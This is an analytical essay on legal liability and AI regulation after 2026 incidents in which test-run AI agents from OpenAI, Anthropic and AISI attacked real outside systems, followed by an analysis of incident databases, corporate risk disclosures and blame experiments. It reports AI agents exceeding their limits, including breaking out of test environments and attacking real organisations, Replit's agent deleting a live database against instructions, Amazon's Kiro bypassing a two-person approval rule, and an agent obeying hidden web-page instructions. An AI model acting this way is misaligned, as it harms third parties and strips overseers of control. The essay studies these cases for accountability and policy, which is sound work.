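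Hugging Face might still recover little in court. Many American courts do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as staff time spent on repairs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but not over negligent software design. The company may not want to sue anyway. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation.

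Anthropic has a better defence for the early incidents, because few people in January expected a model to mistake the internet for a simulation. But checking whether a test environment is online is a simple precaution, and Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have checked more carefully. It has since built software that, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blocks an agent's attempts to escape and alerts a person.

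The behaviour in AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and two days after Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. AISI's agents had open internet access, and nobody was watching them as they worked. AISI says it had once judged this risk acceptable and did not reconsider "quickly enough" as models improved. These facts could support a negligence claim, but such a claim needs a loss, and the maintainer who caught the code seems to have lost mainly time.

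### Whether the experimenters misused the models

Blaming the user is still possible, because in each test the tester was the user. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists AISI as the deployer in its own incident. Because AISI chose the goal, removed the safeguards and allowed internet access, it could hardly put all the blame on the AI system, and it accepts that these choices partly enabled what happened.

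Still, "misuse by the experimenter" is a poor description, because these testers had no harmful purpose. They wanted to measure a danger so that others could guard against it. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to do this kind of testing, and vetted access depends on it. AISI also contrasts what happened with deliberate misuse. "Careless testing" would be fairer, at least for OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alert and AISI's decision to leave internet access open.

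Even that explanation leaves out the models' part in the harm. Different settings would have contained Mythos 5, but they would not have changed its readiness to attack people it could identify as real when asked. The AI systems failed, and careless testing let those failures affect the outside world. Legislators who looked only at the carelessness might require stronger barriers around tests and ignore how companies train their models, while a focus on the models alone might leave future tests connected to the internet.

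The choice of words could also matter under the White House's proposed liability shield, which depends on a third party having broken the law. If AISI's test counted as unlawful misuse, Anthropic could claim that protection for what Mythos 5 did. But no third party seems to have broken the law, so such a shield should not apply. The incidents are useful for judging such proposals because the usual reason for protecting the developer, that someone else intended the harm, is absent.

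### Regulating development, use or neither

Mark MacCarthy and David Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that the law should cover the development of AI as well as its release, because the summer's harm came from badly designed experiments, before customers were involved. Better test environments might have contained these models, but nobody can guarantee that any environment will hold a sufficiently capable one. Nor can anyone yet guarantee alignment, meaning that a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Companies could avoid dangerous experiments until the controls improve, but one that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't, so they all press on. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that policymakers should oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research.

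This is a structural explanation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, and it leads to a rule that binds all competitors. It also addresses a gap, since most AI rules take effect when a company releases or sells something, and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research. MacCarthy and Beier overstate one point when they write that the models involved had not been released to the public. Customers already had Mythos 5 when AISI tested it, though their version had more safeguards than AISI's. Protocols that applied only to unreleased models would not have covered that test. The protocols would also have to bind contractors such as Irregular and government bodies such as AISI.

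In *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc of New York University start from the same doubt about alignment but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a system of AI agents that values companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. Unlike the professor, the system gives different answers when asked to value the same company twice in a day, and about a third of its valuations differ from the average by more than roughly 7%. They could reduce this variation but not remove it. They infer that the law cannot regulate "AI itself" and should instead state, for each use, how much variation is acceptable and what limits apply. A companion chatbot might need age checks and a way to detect users at risk, while a financial tool might have to disclose how much its answers vary.

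Dhar and Sedoc's proposal to regulate AI by its use fits the incidents badly, though it is sensible for a stock-picking tool and they open with the government websites as their example. Limits on companion chatbots would not have stopped an agent in a laboratory from attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that some of the behaviour had become more common during training, which had rewarded it, so random variation does not fully explain what happened. The proposal would work only if "use" included a company's own testing and internal work, which would make it very close to what MacCarthy and Beier want. Dhar and Sedoc add that AI companies have no compliance departments because they have no regulations to comply with, but California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for models were both in force when they wrote this.

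Others, such as Perault, prefer to enforce existing law. That is hard here because no one intended the harm, so there is little criminal law to enforce. That leaves negligence, but victims can't bring a negligence claim unless they know who was responsible. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed that Claude had been in its systems. If Anthropic had not decided to search its records and tell them, neither would have known it had a claim.

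A duty to investigate and report would help with each of these approaches, because regulators would need the resulting records to write sound research protocols and victims would need them to sue. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in the summer that METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such behaviour and have the most serious cases investigated independently and in depth. Air crash investigators already do this without first deciding whom to punish.

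### The Senate draft

By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would go further than the House's Great American AI Act. Stan, drawing on Reuters' reporting, writes that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. By mid-September they had not published the bill's text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

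The draft targets both the model and the company. The model's capabilities would determine whether the rules apply, and the company would owe the duty of care. The power to block a release would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. A duty of care could have helped, but only if a research model counts as one of the company's "products".

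There is no good evidence that the incidents prompted the bill. The talks became public within weeks of the disclosures, which suggests a link. But Cruz described his aim as preventing biological and nuclear catastrophes, and Congress was already arguing about federal rules for developers before the Hugging Face attack.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord concerns AI in general. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The commitments are voluntary. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets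 deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord targets how companies run themselves, so it comes closer to the cause of the incidents than a rule about releases would. An auditor might well have asked why OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover its hacking tests. But the companies have only promised to meet the deadlines, so missing one would not break the law, and neither Irregular nor AISI is among the six.

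The Accord also differs from the White House's position in March, when it wanted "industry-led standards" and asked for no audits. The incidents are a plausible reason for the change, since they were the most conspicuous failures of internal control in the months between. The only direct claim of a link came from IANS, which reported in October that Anthropic's unintended actions had prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. But Anthropic's own account mentions only a briefing. Anthropic published that account ten days after the companies signed the Accord, so the public disclosure, at least, cannot have caused the Accord.

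### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026), it would outlaw AI that is superintelligent or has certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

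The bill's prohibition covers models and their traits, and its pause covers development. Of the three measures, only this bill would clearly have applied to a research model no customer would ever use. Its breadth is also a serious drawback, because it would stop work that has harmed nobody, and Reason objects that it would make some existing systems illegal. Much of what went wrong in July called for smaller fixes, such as leaving a monitor running or switching off a connection.

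The bill came about two months after the incidents, but other events in between make it hard to tell how much the incidents influenced it. MacCarthy and Beier recount that in September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and appeared in almost every media outlet within a week. They think the summer's incidents set off the alarm over extinction, which they consider a distraction. If they are right, the incidents helped the bill indirectly, by making people afraid of extinction, a much larger harm than what had happened to Hugging Face.

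## Incident records, counts of laws and experiments on blame

The Hugging Face attack, the Tesla crashes and the Grok scandal attracted far more attention than most harm from AI does, so they may give a misleading idea of who usually causes such harm and whom legislators usually regulate. Incident databases and collections of laws cover thousands of cases, though in less detail. They can't show whether blame changes the rules people want, which requires experiments.

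### How databases record a cause

AI incident databases are modelled on accident reporting in aviation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that specialist teams investigate air accidents and publish their findings so that the whole industry can learn from them. AI databases have no such teams. The AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC rely largely on press reports and public submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups news stories into events. Coders, now often language models, then label each incident.

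*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known labels for the causes of harm. A coder decides whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was expected, and whether it arose before or after deployment. An "other" label covers unclear cases and harm from the interaction of people and machines.

The labels "human" and "AI" in this scheme do not separate harm caused by users from harm caused by systems. By the definitions on the AI Incident Database, a human cause can be improper use or a developer's poor choice of training data, so a fraudster and a careless engineer get the same label. An AI cause includes "generating harmful content", even if somebody asked for it. In the case of the budgeting chatbot that forged payslips, a coder who focused on the customer's lie would choose "human", while one who focused on the forgery could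 choose "AI".

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook that addresses the dispute over blame more directly. Coders first identify the system's purpose as the provider presents it. They then decide whether the harm came from that use or from misuse and, if from misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party misused the system. The forged payslips would count as misuse by a user. Hiring software that ranks women lower would count as causing harm in its intended use, because that category includes errors, bias and design.

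The codebook tells coders not to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, since that is a legal question. But much of the parties' disagreement in *Benavides* and *Raine* was about foreseeability. Even a perfect count of misuse would not show how much of it the makers should have prevented.

### What the records show

Slattery and colleagues counted 1,725 risks described in 74 earlier frameworks, not events that had happened. Of the risks that could be coded, writers attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, and they described 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. In an earlier edition with fewer sources, the split was 51% AI and 34% humans, according to MIT Sloan. Experts' writing therefore doesn't clearly show which cause is more common, and the result depends on which experts are included.

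Records of actual incidents show a different pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview* uses a language model to apply Slattery and colleagues' labels to the whole AI Incident Database. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compiles a much larger collection from English and Chinese news. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They published totals by type of risk, but the total for "malicious actors and misuse" is a fair proxy for misuse, because their coders chose that type when a person deliberately used AI to do harm.

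| Record | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, early labels | 100 | 72 accidents, 24 unclear, 4 deliberate or expected |
| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | 988 | Cause: AI 71%, human 28%. Intent: unintentional 57%, intentional 42% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | The whole AI Incident Database | About half intentional |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54,386 | Unreliable or incapable systems 20%, cyberattacks and weapons 18%, fraud and manipulation 12% |
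| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 | Malicious actors and misuse 43%, failures and limitations of AI systems 13% |

The 71% and the 43% conflict less than they seem to, although people could quote the first to blame AI systems and the second to blame users. Coders marked 416 incidents in the AI Incident Database as intentional but only 281 as caused by humans. Even if every human-caused incident was intentional, at least 127 incidents must be labeled both "AI" and "intentional". Many of these are probably cases like Grok's, in which an AI system produced harm that a person wanted.

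Misuse seems to be growing as a share of reported harm. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the proportion of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the proportion that coders attributed to humans. Fraud and scams also grew, while failures of capability or robustness fell as a share. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents. The growth in misuse probably explains much of the gap between the early scheme's 4% and the tracker's figure of roughly half, although the two schemes also define intent differently.

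The collections differ more sharply on particular harms. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18% of RiskNet. The AI Incident Database's older set of 988 incidents has 283 under malicious actors, and 277 of those are fraud or disinformation, which leaves only about six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. RiskNet's sources may explain part of the difference, since about two-thirds of its usable reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

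### Harms that fit neither description

A choice between misuse and system failure leaves out a good deal of what happens when organisations put AI to work. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children and gave each one a main failure:

- human, organisational and deployment failures: 779 incidents (59%)
- misuse or abuse: 297 (22%)
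- errors of the model: 196 (15%)
- privacy and data handling: 59 (4%)

The largest group includes products released in settings where they broke expectations about age, safety or consent. In 2023, for example, Snap added a chatbot to an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The group also includes companion chatbots that encourage children to depend on them, which would count as system failure under any definition that covers design. The line between deployment and system failure is therefore less clear than the percentages suggest. Jiao and colleagues also treat their findings on causes as provisional because coders agreed only moderately.

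One of Jiao and colleagues' cases shows why assigning a single cause can mislead. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They coded this as a failure of the system's reliability, but they also note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Either a more accurate detector or a member of staff checking the picture would have helped.

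AI agents raise the same difficulty. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 failures in which a system harmed the people using or encountering it. In 2025 Replit's programming agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, against its user's instructions. Amazon's agent Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, used an engineer's extended access and avoided a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting customers who had never used the agent.

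Wang and colleagues found all twelve of their types of failure at both low and high autonomy, but the two levels differed in how far the harm spread and whether anyone could stop or undo it. Those differences depended on how the deployer had set up the agent as well as on the model. If that is right, a law would miss many agent failures if it only required tests of models, and nearly all of them if it only punished malicious users.

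*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also traced many of 202 privacy and ethics incidents to causes inside organisations, and found that developers and users reported too few incidents themselves.

### What distorts the counts

Press coverage affects all of these figures. Journalists are more likely to report a death, an arrest or a fake video of a politician than a slow change in someone's habits. Jiao and colleagues warn that sexual images may dominate their data partly because dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and seldom produces an event to report. Large and English-speaking companies also receive more attention. The recorded rise in misuse could therefore reflect more press interest in deepfakes as well as more deepfakes.

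The databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Only six of the 30 different incidents appeared in both databases.

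Most counts also ignore the size of an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, so a scandal with millions of images can count the same as a single fake video. Counting victims instead might give more weight to popular products, while counting offenders might give more weight to users.

Coders then have to interpret what the press reported. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's customer-support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues name only Meta and class the incident as an attack on an AI system, a category they group with system failures. A reader who focused on the hackers would call it misuse.

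Human experts also disagree about how severe a harm was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared two experts on ten incidents and found only "fair" agreement on severity. Language models did comparatively well on causes, but ten incidents are too few to establish how reliable the models are. In RiskNet, the model that labelled the incidents matched the reference answers about 80% of the time on whether the cause was human or AI, and 78% of the time on intent. With about a fifth of the labels wrong, the data can support broad comparisons but not differences of a few percentage points.

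Better coding of incident records cannot add facts that journalists didn't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent that leaks private data after reading hidden instructions on a web page. The causes might include the attacker's page, weak filtering by the developer and the agent's mistake in obeying the instructions. An investigator would need logs, the agent's written reasoning and details of its tools to tell these causes apart. Developers rarely publish this material, although OpenAI and Anthropic released some of it about their 2026 tests.

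The records suggest that deliberate misuse and unintended harm are both common. Rules that cover only developers' errors would therefore leave a large problem untouched, as would penalties for users alone. The records do not show how much of either kind of harm a different law would have prevented.

### Which harms companies disclose

Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to see which harms companies treat as risks to themselves. They compared the incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies and found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. They checked whether those filings mentioned the same type of risk.

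Two incidents at Google's parent company, Alphabet, show how the comparison worked. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned of that type of harm in its filings, so Allmendinger and colleagues counted the incident as covered. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in any filing before or after the incident.

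Half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company had not disclosed either before or after they happened. Allmendinger and colleagues found the relevant type of risk in the company's filings for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to the wider information environment and the concentration of power. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and for none of its social system harms.

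Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in who can hold the company accountable. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, but usually no particular person has a claim when the quality of news declines across a whole society. Many of these societal harms are structural, arising from the combined behaviour of platforms, advertisers and users, although a disinformation campaign also has an author who intended the harm.

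Fraud is the exception among the risks that should concern investors. In 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents, the company never disclosed the risk type. In most of these incidents, a user or third party had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Little of the victims' loss reaches the company, partly because of Section 230. Companies still disclosed fraud somewhat more often than the average harm. When they had not disclosed the risk type before an incident, they added it in their next filing for 25% of fraud incidents, compared with 9% of incidents overall.

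The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed even the types of risk that had injured workers or failed customers, perhaps because one incident hardly affects such large businesses. The method is also lenient, since it can count a vague sentence about flawed algorithms as disclosure. OpenAI is missing from the comparison because it did not file with the commission.

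If the explanation is right, the law helps determine which harms a company regards as its own responsibility. A law that shielded developers from the consequences of other people's crimes would give investors less reason to ask about those crimes. Fines would give them more reason. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend that public authorities use fines for harms that nobody can sue over.

### Counting laws by target

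American states have passed far more laws on content and conduct, mostly aimed at people who make or publish harmful content, than laws on the developers of the most advanced AI models. By 2025 nearly every state had passed at least one law on deepfakes, usually about sexual images or elections. Only a handful, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on catastrophic risks from those developers' models.

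AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policy documents from Georgetown's CSET, allows a wider comparison. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that researchers had sorted more than 1,000 of its documents by risk, actor, industry and legislative status. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page, these risks appear in the most documents:

- weaknesses in the security of AI systems
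- failures of governance
- lack of capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

Fraud, the most common kind of malicious incident in the AI Incident Database, is not among them. The risks with the least coverage include the concentration of power, which companies seldom disclose to investors, and harm from several AI agents acting together, which contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

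These results suggest that policy documents, unlike state statutes, focus more on the properties of AI systems than on bad users, but the comparison is rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions that most of the documents are American government proposals, mainly federal ones, and that the language model tends to record coverage where a document only uses governance vocabulary. A bill that died in committee can count as much as a law in force. A document can also discuss a risk without placing a duty on anyone.

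Even an accurate count of laws by target would handle mixed laws poorly. The Take It Down Act targets both publishers and platforms, so it belongs in two columns. The Texas AI law names developers and deployers, but most of its prohibitions require proof of bad intent, so listing it under "developers" would make it look much more like California's SB 53 than it is.

Counting laws also doesn't measure their reach. Fifty state offences may lead to a few dozen prosecutions, while one duty on a developer can change a product with hundreds of millions of users. The EU's AI Act counts as a single law. A better measure would weight each law by how many people or systems it covers, how severe the duty is and how often anyone enforces it.

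Incident records are another way to judge a law's reach. Under the MIT AI Risk Initiative's labels, 5% of reported incidents fall in the EU AI Act's category of prohibited uses and 26% in its high-risk category. About seven in ten would therefore fall outside the Act's strictest rules on use. But the EU risk category was the hardest label for language models to assign. With the original instructions, four of the eight models in the pilot agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance.

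### Experiments on blame

Researchers can study whether blame causes support for a particular rule by running an experiment in which they vary only the description of a harm. This gives better evidence than a count, which cannot show causation.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and an automated system shared control of the car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The result fits Elish's moral crumple zone and resembles the *Benavides* verdict, in which jurors gave the driver twice Tesla's share of the fault.

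Awad and colleagues worried that the public would underreact to faults in automated cars, and suggested that national rules rather than juries should set safety standards. Their participants rated blame but did not choose between laws, so the step from blame to regulation is an inference. Participants in *The Food Warden* treated blame and prevention separately, and people may similarly blame a distracted driver but still want a better alarm in the car.

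The way journalists tell a story can also affect whom the audience holds responsible. Shanto Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) describes a series of experiments on television news in which viewers who saw a report about one poor person tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while those who saw a report about general conditions were more likely to hold society responsible. The size of the effect varied by issue. News about AI often covers a single incident with a named victim and sometimes a named culprit, so it may draw attention to the person nearest the harm even when the journalist takes no side.

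Experiments on climate policy are closer to the choice between individual and systemic remedies. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, told some participants about a measure that enrols households in green energy unless they opt out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, offering this measure as an option reduced support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers made clear how little the measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Something similar could happen with AI if voters believed that identity checks or longer sentences for misuse would solve most of the problem. The comparison is limited, however, because a carbon tax costs voters money directly and requiring developers to test their systems does not.

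A direct test for AI would give randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same event, such as the forged payslips. One group would read mainly about the lying customer, another about the missing filter, and a third about competition between lenders. Every group would then divide a fixed budget among prosecuting fraudsters, testing models and setting common standards for banks. If the groups blamed different parties but divided the budget similarly, that would be evidence against the claim that blame determines what the law targets, at least for public opinion. Legislators hear from lobbyists and lawyers as well as voters, so even a large effect would not show that blame changes statutes.

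### Chater and Loewenstein on individual explanations

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish policies that try to change individual behaviour, the "i-frame", from policies that change the system of rules and incentives in which people act, the "s-frame". They argue that companies opposed to systemic reform often promote individual explanations, and can benefit when the public focuses on individuals. For example, the oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and packaging and drinks companies supported the American campaign with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it."

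Chater and Loewenstein include themselves in the criticism. Like many behavioural scientists, they had worked on small changes to individual choices, and they came to believe this research had diverted attention from laws and taxes that would achieve more.

Companies made similar statements in the AI cases. X warned the people who typed requests to Grok, Tesla blamed an inattentive driver, and OpenAI accused Adam Raine of misuse. Each company had a financial reason to blame individuals for the harm, though Grok's users and Tesla's driver had in fact behaved badly. Chater and Loewenstein's argument rests mainly on histories of particular industries, which show what companies said and wanted more clearly than they show whether the message changed the law.

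In February 2021 Tesla warned investors that its cars had been in fatal accidents and that it expected more. Its filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. In court, however, it blamed the driver, George McGee. A company can consistently expect accidents and believe that drivers cause them. But the filings show that Tesla treated repeated crashes as a predictable business risk, which is awkward for any company that later presents one crash as a single person's failing.

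### Three explanations for the choice of target

One claim is that blame determines what a law targets, and a rival claim is that interests determine whom people blame. A third possible explanation is that lawmakers simply pass what is easiest to draft and enforce.

Ease of drafting explains the large number of deepfake laws better than the other two explanations do. Every state already has criminal offences about harassment, fraud or intimate images, and a legislator can extend one to AI in a page or two. A law on frontier developers needs a threshold for computing power, a definition of catastrophe and officials who can understand a safety report. Once one state has written a law, others can copy it with less work, as New York did when it adopted California's division between large and small frontier developers.

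But rules about use are not always easier than rules about models. The EU had to postpone its rules on high-risk uses, partly because technical standards were late, while its rules for models took effect on time. Laws that are easy to write can also be hard to enforce. For example, it would be hard to enforce an offence against each of Grok's many users. Ease of drafting seems to influence legislators more than ease of enforcement, perhaps because they get credit when they pass a law and someone else has to apply it.

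Commercial interests explain how severe legal duties are better than they explain who bears them. California weakened the duties between SB 1047 and SB 53 but still placed them on developers. OpenAI supported a liability shield in Illinois that would have applied even when no user had done wrong. France opposed rules for models once it had a company of its own to protect. Commercial pressure is strong but far from decisive. Anthropic opposed the Illinois shield, Meta supported an Act that gave it new duties, and the French, German and Italian campaign against binding rules for models failed.

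The evidence that blame determines what the law regulates is strongest just after a scandal. Public anger over Grok brought a British offence into force sooner, though it did not change the wording. Incident records are weaker evidence. The share of incidents with a human cause rose from 2021 to 2025, yet California and New York adopted their rules for frontier developers in 2025. Those rules concern disasters that have not happened, so past incidents were unlikely to shape them.

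Many laws fit more than one explanation. The Take It Down Act fits all three because it followed a case with an obvious culprit, had Meta's support and contained a short criminal offence. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images is more informative because it is hard to apply and exposes AI companies to large fines, yet legislators added it after the Grok scandal, when many people had come to blame the tool's maker as well as its users.
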